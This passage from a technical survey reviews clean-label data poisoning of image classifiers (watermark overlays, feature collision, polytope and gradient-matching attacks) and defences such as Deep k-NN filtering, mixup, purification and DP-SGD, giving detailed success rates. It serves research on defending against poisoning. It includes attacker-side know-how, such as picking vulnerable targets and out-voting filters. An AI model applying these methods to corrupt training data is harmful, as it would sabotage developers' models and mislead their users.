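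How visible the watermark is depends on the target and the classes. Dogs with a faint bird in them look cleaner than frogs with a faint airplane, and the attacks using dogs and birds also succeeded more often. An attacker who can choose among several targets may therefore not have to trade success for concealment. Shafahi and colleagues add that an annotator doesn't know which target to look for and normally doesn't see the poisons side by side. Someone who saw them together would be more likely to notice the watermark, because the same shape appears in all of them. If the 50 pictures were averaged, the different frogs would blur together, but the airplane would still make up 30% of the result.

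For larger pictures that contain several objects, they suggest, but did not test, adding the target as a natural part of the scene, where it could have a higher opacity without looking out of place. For example, the attacker could put the airplane in the sky behind a frog, or add Bob to a group photo that includes Alice so that the classifier misidentifies him as her.

Schwarzschild and colleagues are less convinced that the poisons look unaltered. They show a cat that the attack has changed beyond recognition, and list the attack among those described as clean-label that don't always produce clean labels. Both the overlay and the collision algorithm can cause such damage. The algorithm adds its own changes on top of the overlay, and this version restrains them only by penalizing the total squared change, with no limit on any one pixel. A NIPS reviewer had warned that people may notice a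 change even when its total is small. Qiu likewise thinks an attacker would have to inspect the pictures by eye, because simple distance measures cannot guarantee that a poison still resembles its base image.

When Schwarzschild and colleagues limited the change in each pixel value to 8 steps, the success rate fell from 92% to 7%. In this setting, feature collision seems to need visible changes. Poisoning is still possible within this limit, since Huang and colleagues' attack succeeded under it every time with about 25 poisons.

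Such limits are now normal in tests of defences. Han and colleagues still used feature collision as one of their test attacks in 2026, but they capped the change at 8, 16 or 22 steps. A 30% overlay exceeds even the 22-step cap wherever the target and the base image differ by more than 73 steps, as a bright sky and a dark frog would. Their feature collision results are therefore weak evidence about poisons that carry a full watermark.

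## What decides whether the attack succeeds

Schwarzschild and colleagues measured the 92% success rate for watermarked poisons on one small network trained in one way. To find out how much those conditions matter, they changed them one at a time and ran 100 attacks after each change. They don't mention removing the 30% watermark in any of these tests, so the poisons presumably kept it.

| Change to the original conditions | Successful attacks out of 100 |
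|---|---|
| None | 92 |
| Normalisation and augmentation, trained with Adam | 42 |
| Normalisation and augmentation, trained with SGD | 51 |
| ResNet-18 instead of the small AlexNet | 4 |
| Poisons made for the small AlexNet, victim uses ResNet-18 | 4 |
| Network pretrained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100 | 16 |
| Target mirrored left to right | 7 |

Normalisation rescales the pixel values to a standard average and spread. Augmentation trains the network on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures. Adam and SGD (stochastic gradient descent) are two common training algorithms.

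### Ordinary training practice

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison, but their results support this for the convex polytope attack, not for feature collision. The convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 37% with Adam to 12% with SGD. For feature collision with normalisation and augmentation, nine more attacks succeeded against SGD than against Adam, a small difference that could be chance. Normalisation and augmentation caused most of the drop in the success of watermarked poisons, but they were introduced together, so it is unclear which was responsible.

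The paper describes both as additions to the pretraining. If the later training on the poisoned data did not change, the poisons themselves were not shifted or mirrored, and the attack got harder because it started from a better network. Augmentation raised the small AlexNet's accuracy on clean test images from 74% to 82% with Adam and 86% with SGD.

Changing the network harmed the attack far more. Only four attacks in 100 succeeded against ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with connections that skip over layers. ResNet-18 is much more widely used than the small AlexNet. It apparently made no difference whether the attacker prepared the poisons on a ResNet-18 or on a different network. This is the strongest evidence that watermarking depends on a weak victim, although the collision algorithm kept the settings of the original attack, and an attacker who tuned them for ResNet-18 might do better.

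The fair comparison for the 16% with a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 is 4%, because both tests used ResNet-18. Separate pretraining data may therefore have helped the attacker. One possible reason is that the feature layers stayed frozen in this test, as they do in the paper's standard benchmark, and frozen layers are the easiest case for feature collision.

The poisons depend heavily on the exact target picture. Schwarzschild and colleagues could not photograph the objects in CIFAR-10 again, so they flipped the target as a crude substitute for a new photograph, and the success rate fell to 7%. A flip is a harsh test for a network that has never trained on mirrored pictures, but an attacker whose target is a physical object, such as a car passing a camera, still can't expect a success rate near 92%.

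### The number of poisons

Papers usually state the poison budget as a percentage, which is a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share of poisons at 1% and varied the size of the training set. Feature collision succeeded 46% of the time with 5 poisons among 500 images, and 78% of the time with 500 among 50,000. The convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26% over the same change. Each figure comes from about 50 attempts. Oddly, 500 poisons in the full dataset did worse than the 50 in the original test, and the paper doesn't explain why.

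A Google Images search for each CIFAR-10 class gives an estimate of how many pictures one attacker could realistically place. Among the first 100 results for each class, the most common source supplied between 5 pictures (for frogs) and 14 (for dogs). Fifty watermarked frogs would be 1% of the frogs in CIFAR-10, well below the 5% that one source supplied in the search. These percentages matter more for datasets with many classes. With 1,000 classes of equal size, 10% of one class is only 0.01% of the whole dataset.

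### Results under a common standard

Because earlier papers had all used different conditions, Schwarzschild and colleagues also set up a benchmark with the same rules for every attack. No pixel value may change by more than 8 steps out of 255, which rules out a 30% overlay in all but the rare places where the two pictures nearly match. In the transfer-learning part, the victim trains a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, 25 of them poisons, on top of a frozen network pretrained on CIFAR-100. Feature collision succeeded in 22% of attempts when the attacker knew the network and 7% when the attacker didn't. (Another table in the same paper gives 16% and 3.5%.)

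Increasing the number of poisoned pictures from 100 to 250 raised the success rate against a known network from 59% to 93%. But the training set has only 250 pictures of each class, so with 250 poisons the attacker would have altered every picture of the base class.

Han and colleagues followed the same protocol in 2026 with 500 poisons and a ResNet-18. Feature collision succeeded in 15% of attempts when pixels could change by up to 8 steps, 25% at 16 steps and 35% at 22 steps. Each setting had 20 attempts, so the successes numbered 3, 5 and 7. The trend is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the earlier finding that feature collision needs visible changes.

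### Starting from random weights

Feature collision nearly always fails when the victim trains a network from random weights. In the benchmark, attacks with 500 poisons in the full CIFAR-10 training set succeeded 1.3% of the time on average across three kinds of network.

In their random-weights test, Huang and colleagues report 0% success at every poison budget, using 60 networks per budget, six for each of ten target birds. They don't state whether these poisons carried a watermark. They discuss the watermark in their comparison on pretrained networks, but describe the poisons in the random-weights test only as made by feature collision. The 0% is therefore a result about feature collision, and it is unclear whether watermarking was also tested.

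Feature collision can sometimes succeed even when the network is trained from random weights. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) used the feature-collision objective to poison 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained 80 networks from random weights. On ResNet-18, with pixel changes of up to 16 steps, one of the 80 attacks succeeded. On a six-layer network, with changes of up to 32 steps, 42 did. Both the network and the pixel limit differed between the two tests, so we can't tell which mattered more, but the results suggest that a shallow network and visible changes can make feature collision work.

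The usual explanation is that the attacker makes the collision in the feature space of one trained network, and a network that starts from other random weights develops a different feature space. That applies to the optimised pixel changes, but not obviously to the overlay, which contains the target's shapes whatever the weights are. None of these tests clearly shows whether 50 frog images with an airplane overlaid at 30% opacity would poison a network trained from random weights.

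Huang and colleagues' own attack, MetaPoison, does work against networks trained from random weights. They simulate two training steps on each of 24 substitute networks, all at different stages of training, and change the poisons' pixels to lower the average loss on the target with its false label. They then train each network a little further, restarting it from new random weights when it reaches the last stage. The variety is essential because poisons made with a single network overfit to it and were ineffective against others. With poisons making up 1% of the training set, 40–90% of attacks succeeded, depending on the network and the classes. The disadvantage is the amount of computation, which Geiping and colleagues put at the equivalent of nearly 8,900 passes through the training data.

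### Surrounding the target

The convex polytope attack is the one that Zhu and colleagues used to surround a frog with poisoned ships in feature space. With poisons $p_j$ and target $t$, the attacker minimises

$$\Big\|f(t) - \sum_j c_j\, f(p_j)\Big\|^2 \quad\text{with}\quad c_j \ge 0,\ \ \sum_j c_j = 1$$

while keeping every pixel within a fixed limit. The weights $c_j$ are free, so no single poison has to lie next to the target, as long as some weighted average of them does. An overlay works on the pixels, and the previous section showed that a blend of target and base image can never make the target an average of the poisons there. The polytope attack gets around this by working in feature space, and it doesn't need to put any visible part of the target into the poisons.

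The bullseye polytope attack aims for the centre of the shape that the poisons span. Suppose that feature space has a single coordinate, with one poison at 0 and another at 10. A target at 0.1 is between them, which satisfies the convex polytope objective, but if training shifts the target by 0.2 it may end up outside. A target at 5 has much more room. This fits the benchmark results, in which the bullseye version succeeded 85% of the time against a known, frozen network and the older version 33%. Neither helps much when the features themselves are new:

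| Attack (changes of up to 8 steps) | Last layer only, network known | Last layer only, network unknown | All layers from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 1% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 9% | 2% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

These CIFAR-10 figures come from Schwarzschild and colleagues. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the bullseye attack succeeded in 44% of attempts when training started from random weights, against 32% for gradient matching and 4% for feature collision. There were only 25 attempts, and the 250 poisons made up half of the 500 training pictures in one class. On CIFAR-10 the poisons made up a tenth of a class, which probably explains part of the difference between the results on the two datasets.

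### Imitating the target's gradient

Gradient matching, the attack introduced in *Witches' Brew*, ignores where the poisons lie in feature space. Geiping and colleagues start from the simplest attack, which is to add the target to the training set under the false label. Each time the network trained on that picture, its weights would move in some direction $g_t$, the gradient of the loss on the target with the false label. A clean-label attacker can't add that picture, but can look for correctly labelled poisons whose gradients $g_i$ add up to something that points the same way. The attacker minimises

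$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{\big\langle g_t,\ \sum_i g_i\big\rangle}{\|g_t\|\ \big\|\sum_i g_i\big\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The gradients cover the weights of every layer, whereas feature collision uses only the output of the last feature layer.

This is why the attack can work when the victim trains from random weights. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the victim's training gradient stays within a fixed angle of less than 90 degrees from $g_t$, and the steps are small enough, every step also lowers the loss on the falsely labelled target. The proof doesn't guarantee success, because the attacker can only arrange this alignment on one trained network. But when they measured the alignment throughout the training of a poisoned ResNet-18, it stayed positive on average. In clean training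 it started positive and then turned negative.

An overlay produces some of this alignment without any optimisation. Take the simplified linear classifier from the previous section, where the target and the base images are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. The gradient on a picture then points along the picture itself. For one poison with an opacity of 0.3, the cosine with the target's gradient is

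$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.7^2}} \approx 0.39$$

For 50 poisons made from different base images, the target's share adds up and the base images' shares mostly don't:

$$\frac{50 \times 0.3}{\sqrt{(50 \times 0.3)^2 + 50 \times 0.7^2}} \approx 0.95$$

So in this toy case, 50 faint overlays push the classifier in almost the same direction as the mislabelled target would. As with the earlier calculation, the effect must be weaker in a real network, not least because a network that already classifies the blends as frogs produces only small gradients on them. But the calculation suggests that overlays and gradient matching are more similar than they look. Geiping and colleagues note that without a limit on pixel changes, the best single poison for their objective is the target itself, which is a watermark at full opacity.

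Gradient matching is also sensitive to training conditions. Against a ResNet-18 trained without augmentation, it succeeded every time with 500 poisons and changes of up to 16 steps. When the victim used augmentation, the success rate fell to 32.5%. It recovered to 91% when the attacker shifted and mirrored the poisons while optimising them. An attacker using watermarking could presumably do something similar, but the watermarking tests in the table at the start of this section don't include such an attacker.

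The attack also scales to ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures. With 0.05% of the training set poisoned and changes of up to 8 steps, it succeeded 80% of the time on a ResNet-18 trained from random weights. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the poisons all come from one of them, so 0.05% of the training set is about half of that class. By the Google Images count, no single source supplies close to that share. Huang and colleagues point out the same limit and tried spreading the poisons over all ten classes of CIFAR-10. The target then received the attacker's label 40–50% of the time, but the attacker had to poison 10% of the dataset.

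### Some targets are much easier than others

Success rates vary widely between individual targets, which an average does not show. In the September 2026 revision of their paper, Xu and colleagues used gradient matching on the first 100 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set and tried to give each airplane each of the nine wrong labels. For each of these 900 attacks, they trained eight ResNet-18 networks from random weights. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded in all eight networks and 17.44% succeeded in at most three.

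Xu and colleagues propose four measures to predict which targets are vulnerable, all of them computed without running an attack. Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) records how consistently clean training gets the target right:

$$\mathrm{EPA} = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (m, n) \text{ for which } f_{m,n}(x_t) = y_t}{M \times N}$$

Here $f_{m,n}$ is the network from training run $m$ after epoch $n$, $y_t$ is the target's true label, and there are $M$ runs of $N$ epochs each. For CIFAR-10, 100 runs of 40 epochs gave 4,000 predictions per picture. One picture of a car was classified correctly in 3,995 of them, an EPA of 0.9988, and only 22% of the attacks on it succeeded. Another was classified correctly in 2,710, an EPA of 0.6775, and 90% succeeded. When the true label is unknown, EPA can be replaced by the dominant prediction score, which is the share of predictions that went to the most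 common label, right or wrong.

Among airplanes, gradient matching succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 targets with the highest EPA and 94% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. In a smaller test with ten targets in each group, raising the budget from 1% to 5% increased success on high-EPA targets only from 64% to 73%, whereas a budget of 0.1% succeeded 70% of the time on low-EPA targets. For some images, adding more poison seems to help less than choosing an easier target.

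In between, EPA is much less informative. For 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was −0.144, so it accounts for about 2% of the variation. For the bullseye attack, the correlation was −0.511, which accounts for about 26%. EPA did not predict success reliably on TinyImageNet. In one comparison, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of high-EPA targets and 25% of low-EPA ones, the reverse of the prediction. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since TinyImageNet has only 500 training pictures per class.

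They tested feature collision separately, training only the last layer of a frozen network and using only targets that every clean run ended up classifying correctly. It succeeded on 1.2% of high-EPA targets and 28.4% of low-EPA ones, while the bullseye attack succeeded on 49.8% and 94.7%. They mention no watermark and limit visible changes to the poisons, so these percentages are weak evidence about a 30% overlay. Shafahi and colleagues found a difference in the same direction with watermarked poisons, which did somewhat better on the airplanes the network was least sure of.

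Confidence and EPA measure different things. Xu and colleagues compared a high-EPA group of airplane pictures with a lower-EPA group on which the finished network was even more confident. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the first group and 91% on the second. They infer that final confidence doesn't predict vulnerability. However, the test is biased against confidence as a predictor, because they included only lower-EPA pictures with confidence above 98%, so confidence could barely vary.

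### Which wrong label is easiest

EPA and the dominant prediction score are the same whichever label the attacker wants, yet an airplane may be easy to pass off as a bird and hard to pass off as a frog. The other two measures depend on the label. Poisoning distance asks how large a single training step on the falsely labelled target would have to be to change the prediction:

$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x_t;\, w_c - \eta\, g) = y_p\}, \qquad g = \nabla_w\, \ell(x_t, y_p;\, w_c)$$

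where $w_c$ are the weights of a clean network and $y_p$ is the label the attacker wants. For a two-class linear classifier, δ is easy to work out by hand. Let a positive score mean "airplane", and let the target be a vector of length 1 with a score of 1, which a sigmoid turns into a 73% probability. A step of size η on the false label lowers the score by 0.73η, so δ = 1/0.73, or about 1.4. A target with a score of 2 has a probability of 88% and a δ of about 2.3, and is harder to poison by this measure.

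The budget bound τ estimates how many poisons it would take to hold the network at the altered weights $w_p$ that this step produces. Training can settle there only if the pull of the poisons cancels the pull of the clean pictures. With $g(D_c)$ as the average gradient on the clean data at $w_p$, this requires a share of poisons of at least

$$\tau = \max\left\{\frac{\langle w_p,\, g(D_c)\rangle}{W\big((c-1)/e\big)},\ 0\right\}$$

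where $c$ is the number of classes and $W$ is Lambert's function, which returns the number $x$ for which $xe^x$ equals its input. For a linear classifier, the denominator is the most that a single poison can contribute to the cancellation. With ten classes it is about 1.10. If the numerator were 0.0055, τ would be 0.005, or 250 poisons for 50,000 clean pictures.

τ applies to one particular set of altered weights. Other weights that also misclassify the target might need fewer poisons, so despite its name, τ isn't the minimum number of poisons for a successful attack. The theorem behind τ was originally about two-class linear classifiers.

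Both measures are reasonably good rough guides to which wrong labels are easier to induce. Xu and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest wrong labels to induce for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. δ was lower for the easier label in every class except cats and horses, and τ was lower in every class except dogs and horses. The differences are often small compared with the variation between individual pictures. For airplanes, the average δ was 0.105 for the easiest label and 0.119 for the hardest, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.04.

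### Tests from 2026

Recent tests show that targeted poisoning still works. Without a defence, Han and colleagues found success rates of 95–100% for the bullseye attack on a pretrained ResNet-18 and 75–100% for gradient matching on one trained from random weights. *TraceGuard* (2026) compares defences for CLIP-type models, which learn to match pictures with captions. Its targeted attack apparently succeeded every time without a defence, since two of the ten defences lowered the success rate by 100 percentage points.

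No known 2026 study tests watermarked poisons on a current architecture or pretrained model. The closest test is the one by Schwarzschild and colleagues on ResNet-18, in which four of 100 attacks succeeded.

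## Filtering out poisons and altering the training images

A developer can try to remove the poisons before training, or change all the training images so that the poisons lose their effect. Most tests of these defences used poisons with small pixel changes and no watermark. The main exception is a test of Deep k-NN, a filter that compares each image's label with the labels of similar images. The filter stopped every attack in that test.

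### Comparing each label with its neighbours

Peri, Gupta and colleagues introduced the filter in *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. It has five steps:

1. Run every training image through a trained network and record its features.
2. For each image, find the k images closest to it in feature space.
3. Find the most common label among those k neighbours.
4. Remove the image if its own label is a different one.
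5. Train on the images that remain.

This procedure detects feature collisions. The poison is labelled "frog" but has to lie close to the target, an airplane that lies among other airplanes. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of airplanes, so with k = 5,000, most of the poison's neighbours are airplanes, and 49 other poisons can't outvote them. An attacker could escape the filter by moving the poisons back among the frogs, but then they would no longer collide with the target.

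Peri and colleagues repeated the watermarking attack on the small AlexNet, with 16 sets of 50 poisons that had all succeeded without a defence. The attacker did not know about the filter. They also tried three simpler filters:

| Filter | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN, k = 5,000 | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Distance from the class average | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% |
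| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 37.5% |
| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 12.5% |

The second filter removes the 1% of images in each class whose features lie farthest from the class average. With 50 poisons among the 5,050 images labelled "frog", it removed 50 images, about half of them poisons. Removing a larger share might have caught more poisons, along with more clean images. The one-class SVM draws a boundary around each class and removes the images outside it.

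This test favoured Deep k-NN. The network that supplied the features had trained only on the clean images and had already fitted them, so they probably formed tight clusters in which few clean images had labels different from their neighbours'. The filter could work much less well with features from a network trained on the poisoned images. After a successful watermarking attack, that network places both the poisons and the target among the frogs, where the label "frog" looks normal. The filter therefore seems to need features from a network that has not learned from the poisons.

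### How many neighbours to count

If k, the number of neighbours the filter checks for each image, is more than twice the number of poisons, the poisons can't form a majority in any neighbourhood. The developer doesn't know how many poisons there are, so Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class. A much larger k includes too many images from other classes, so the filter starts to remove clean images.

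The target's class also has to be large enough to win the vote. In tests with convex polytope poisons, the filter became unreliable when the target's class had less than about 70% as many images as the other classes. Duplicating images in the smaller class until it was as large as the others restored nearly perfect protection.

*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) tested the filter against the attack of the same name, using 500 training images. Attacks with ten poisons succeeded in 58% of attempts without the filter, 31% with k = 8 and less than 1% with k = 22. The filter missed most of the poisons when they outnumbered the images of the target's class.

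The filter also did worse when the target belonged to none of the classes, such as a flower that the attacker wanted the network to classify as a ship. With k = 50, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. It stopped completely only when k was above 150 and the filter removed more than 70 of the 500 images, 45 of them clean.

Aghakhani and colleagues did not use watermarks and assumed an attacker who was unaware of the filter. They point out that an attacker who knew about it could add extra poisons close to the existing ones to win the vote. This looks practical against a small training set, but it would take thousands of poisons against 5,000 airplane images with k = 5,000.

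### Tests of filters in 2026

Han and colleagues compared Deep k-NN with newer filters, including their own, SAGE. Each attack used 500 poisons in CIFAR-10, and the ranges below cover all three limits on pixel changes that they tested.

| Filter | Feature collision succeeds | Bullseye polytope succeeds | Gradient matching succeeds | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15–35% | 95–100% | 75–100% | 0 |
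| Deep k-NN | 0–10% | 0–20% | 5–10% | 205–406 |
| Meta-Sift | 15–35% | 25–40% | 20–60% | 1,000 |
| EPIC | 0% | 0–15% | 5–10% | 9,190–20,174 |
| SAGE | 0% | 0% | 0–5% | 769–995 |

Meta-Sift ranks the images by how clean they appear, and Han and colleagues discarded the 1,000 lowest-ranked. EPIC drops images whose gradients are unlike those of other images, and here it removed between 18% and 40% of the training set.

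SAGE starts with 22 images that someone has already checked: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two known poisons. It compares each remaining image with these 22 to estimate the probability that the image is a poison, giving more weight to the checked images it most resembles. SAGE removes the image if the estimate is 50% or more. The features it compares come from a network trained on CIFAR-100, so the poisons cannot influence them. In every CIFAR-10 test, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisons.

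The difficulty with SAGE is that someone has to find two poisons first. It might work well against watermarked poisons, because they all contain the same overlay and so probably resemble one another, but these tests didn't include any. Han and colleagues also discuss an attacker who makes the poisons more varied to avoid detection, but they leave testing this to future work.

The results for Deep k-NN are hard to explain. It detected only 19 to 56 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons on average, yet the attack's success rate fell to 10% or less. The network's accuracy also fell, from 95% to about 90%, although the filter had removed fewer than 250 of the 50,000 images. Removing so few images can hardly explain a five-point drop, so the training after filtering probably differed in some other way, which may also have weakened the attack.

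*DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) reports that gradient matching still succeeded in 90% of attempts against Deep k-NN. This is easier to believe because gradient matching doesn't need to put the poisons next to the target.

### Blending random training images

Borgnia and colleagues propose a defence that keeps every image. It uses mixup, an augmentation that trains the network on weighted averages of randomly chosen images $x_i$ and their labels $y_i$:

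$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i y_i$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. If an image of a frog and an image of a truck each get a weight of one half, the network trains on the blended picture with the label "half frog, half truck". Four-way mixup blends four images instead of two. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and divides the label in proportion to the area each image covers.

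Feature collision succeeded in 80% of 20 attempts without a defence, and in 5% with either mixup or CutMix. The convex polytope attack was harder to stop. Its success rate fell from 95% to 70% with mixup and to 50% with CutMix. Borgnia and colleagues attribute the difference to the way convex polytope poisons surround the target, whereas feature collision makes each poison separately. They don't describe any attempt to adapt either attack to the augmentation.

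*DP-InstaHide* also doesn't specify whether its feature-collision poisons had watermarks. It reports following the constraints of the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, which would rule out a 30% overlay. But in that benchmark's CIFAR-10 transfer test, feature collision with 25 poisons fell far short of the 80% success rate in *DP-InstaHide*, while watermarked poisons matched that rate in a separate test on airplanes and frogs. The 80% rate may therefore come from watermarks or from some other difference in the settings.

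In an earlier paper, *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020), the attacker prepared for the defence by computing gradient-matching poisons on a network trained with the same augmentation as the victim's. The poisons had no watermark, and pixels could change by at most 16 steps.

| Augmentation | Success, unprepared attacker | Success, prepared attacker | Accuracy on clean images |
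|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

Cutout blanks out a random patch of the image. MaxUp makes several altered versions of each image, here four with different patches missing, and trains on the one with the highest loss.

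The title's claim of no accuracy tradeoff holds only for the milder augmentations. The two that nearly stop an attacker who hasn't prepared for them lower accuracy by about five and six points, and a prepared attacker still succeeds against four-way mixup more than half the time.

### Why blending might weaken an overlay

Mixup blends the pixels of images, as watermarking does. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that it could still protect against watermarking because it dilutes the poisons with images that are probably clean. If a poison contains 30% of the target, an equal blend with one other image reduces that to 15%, and an equal blend of four images reduces it to 7.5%.

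This is probably only part of the explanation. In ordinary mixup, each image takes part in about two blends per epoch, with half its usual weight in each on average. Each blended picture therefore contains less of the target, but the network is trained on just as much of it in total.

The labels may matter more, although nobody seems to have tested this on watermarked poisons. The attacker labels a blend of 30% airplane and 70% frog simply "frog", whereas Mixup would label it "30% airplane, 70% frog". About 2% of random pairs in CIFAR-10 consist of an airplane and a frog, so an epoch of 50,000 blends contains around 1,000 of these. They all train the network to treat a faint airplane as evidence of an airplane, and the attacker has only 50 poisons to train it otherwise. Mixup could also slightly help the attack, because a network that responds to the faint airplane makes a larger error on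 the poison's label, and the attack works through the correction of that error.

Blending also disturbs the optimised pixel changes. The attacker computes them to bring one particular image close to the target in feature space, and blending that image equally with a picture of a truck presumably moves it away again. In Shafahi and colleagues' test on one airplane, the overlay failed without these pixel changes.

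### The privacy argument for mixup

The "DP" in *DP-InstaHide* stands for differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one training example barely alters the probability of any outcome of training. Borgnia and colleagues get such a guarantee by adding random noise to each blended image. They prove that releasing $T$ blends of $k$ images each, with Laplacian noise of scale $\sigma$, satisfies differential privacy with

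$$\varepsilon \le \frac{T}{k\sigma}$$

where a smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. Each image supplies only 1/k of a blend, so the same amount of noise hides it better.

In practice, MaxUp combined with noise of scale 16/255 completely stopped a gradient-matching attacker who had prepared for the defence. Borgnia and colleagues found that the theory predicts the success of mixup with noise surprisingly well.

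However, the theorem guarantees very little at these noise levels. It assumes that the pixel values of any two images differ by at most 1 in total. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If two images differ by a quarter of the brightness range on average, the total is 768. With four-way mixup and noise of 16/255, the same argument then allows the replacement of one image to change the probability of a single noisy blend by a factor of up to

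$$e^{768/(4 \times 0.063)} \approx e^{3000}$$

The theory may still predict correctly that wider blends and more noise help, but the protection in these experiments is an empirical result.

### Training on home-made poisons

Adversarial training was originally a defence against altered test images. The developer changes each training image slightly to maximise the network's loss. Peri and colleagues found that this also stopped 98.6% of convex polytope attacks, but average accuracy fell from 94% to 85%.

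Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, replace the altered test images with poisons that the developer makes during training. For every batch, the training program does the following:

1. It splits the images at random into future poisons and mock targets. In the main tests, each image had a 75% chance of becoming a poison.
2. It picks a false label for the mock targets.
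3. It runs five steps of a known poisoning attack against the current network, changing the pixels of the future poisons.
4. It trains the network on both groups with their original labels.

The network is thus trained to classify the targets correctly in the presence of poisons. Geiping and colleagues plotted the features of a defended network and found that it assigned real poisons close to the target to the target's class despite their training labels, as if they were mislabelled members of that class.

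With the last layer retrained, feature collision succeeded in 100% of attempts against an undefended ResNet-18 and 15% against a defended one. The defence reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 0% on networks trained from random weights, and that of the bullseye attack from 80% to 0% when all layers were retrained. Each figure comes from 20 attempts. The poisons could change pixels by at most 16 steps, and Geiping and colleagues do not mention watermarks.

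Where the attack allowed it, the attackers prepared their poisons on a network trained with the same defence and settings as the victim's. When the victim started from a pretrained network, the attackers had that exact network. This was a harder test than most of the filters were given.

Convex polytope poisons did better against the defence. In a small transfer-learning test, their success rate fell from 90% (±10.00) without the defence to 40% (±16.32) with it. These standard errors suggest about ten attempts in each condition, or nine successes without the defence and four with it. The defence probably helped, but the true success rate against it could plausibly be from about 10% to 70%. Geiping and colleagues do not report how the defence affected accuracy in this test.

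In the gradient-matching test, the defence lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3% and increased training time from 16 minutes to more than four hours. Against the bullseye attack on the last layer, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.6%, and the attack still succeeded 10% of the time. Two filters, activation clustering and spectral signatures, stopped this attack and kept accuracy above 91%. Activation clustering splits each class's features into two groups, while spectral signatures looks for images that stand out along the main direction of variation. However, Geiping and colleagues had given the filters the exact number of poisons, which a real developer wouldn't know.

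In the same comparison, the bullseye attack still had a 75% success rate against Deep k-NN, compared with 0–20% in Han and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is the choice of k. Geiping and colleagues based k on the number of poisons, apparently using twice that number, or 1,000, while Han and colleagues used the class size of 5,000.

Geiping and colleagues describe mixup as a special case of their method, with watermarking as the attack simulated during training. This description fits how mixup blends pixels but not how it labels images. When the defender watermarks a frog image with a faint airplane, the image keeps the label "frog", which trains the network to ignore the airplane, whereas mixup divides the label between the two classes, which trains the network to detect the airplane. Either approach could protect the target, but Geiping and colleagues did not test which works better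 against real watermarked poisons.

### Rebuilding every image

Data purification runs each training image through a program that cleans it. *PureVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to compress a CIFAR-10 image into an 8 × 8 grid, then replaces each entry with the closest of 512 learned codes. A second network rebuilds the image from the codes. Small pixel changes tend to disappear because the codes can't represent them exactly. The purifier can learn from the poisoned training set because 99% of its images are clean.

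| Defence | Gradient matching succeeds | Accuracy | Bullseye polytope succeeds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 94.8% | 46% | 89.8% |
| JPEG compression | 0% | 90.0% | 0% | 90.4% |
| PureGen, diffusion version | 0% | 90.9% | 0% | 91.5% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0% | 92.8% | 0% | 91.4% |

PureGen, an earlier purifier, refines each image in hundreds of small steps. PureVQ-GAN processes it in one pass and is more than 50 times faster. JPEG compression also stopped both attacks, so the main advantage of the learned purifiers is better accuracy on clean images.

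Branch and colleagues describe attacks that change pixels by at most 8 or 16 brightness steps, and they report no test with watermarks or with an attacker who knew about the purifier. A watermark would probably survive purification better than such small changes do. They report a quality of more than 40 decibels for the rebuilt images, which corresponds to a typical error of less than 3 steps, whereas a 30% overlay can change a pixel by 76. A purifier that accurate would leave the faint airplane in the picture, but it might still stop the attack by erasing the optimised changes underneath.

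## Clipping and adding noise to gradients during training

A developer can leave the images as they are and limit how far any one of them moves the network's weights. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) does this at every training step. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues developed the usual version in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) to stop trained networks from revealing their training data. Hong and colleagues later tested it against poisoning and found that it often stopped a single poisoned image but could not stop several without ruining the classifier.

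### The DP-SGD update

Each image in a batch produces a gradient, a list of numbers that says how the loss on that image would change with each weight. Ordinary training averages these gradients and moves the weights a small step against the average. DP-SGD changes the step to

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{L}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \|g_i\|/C)} + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

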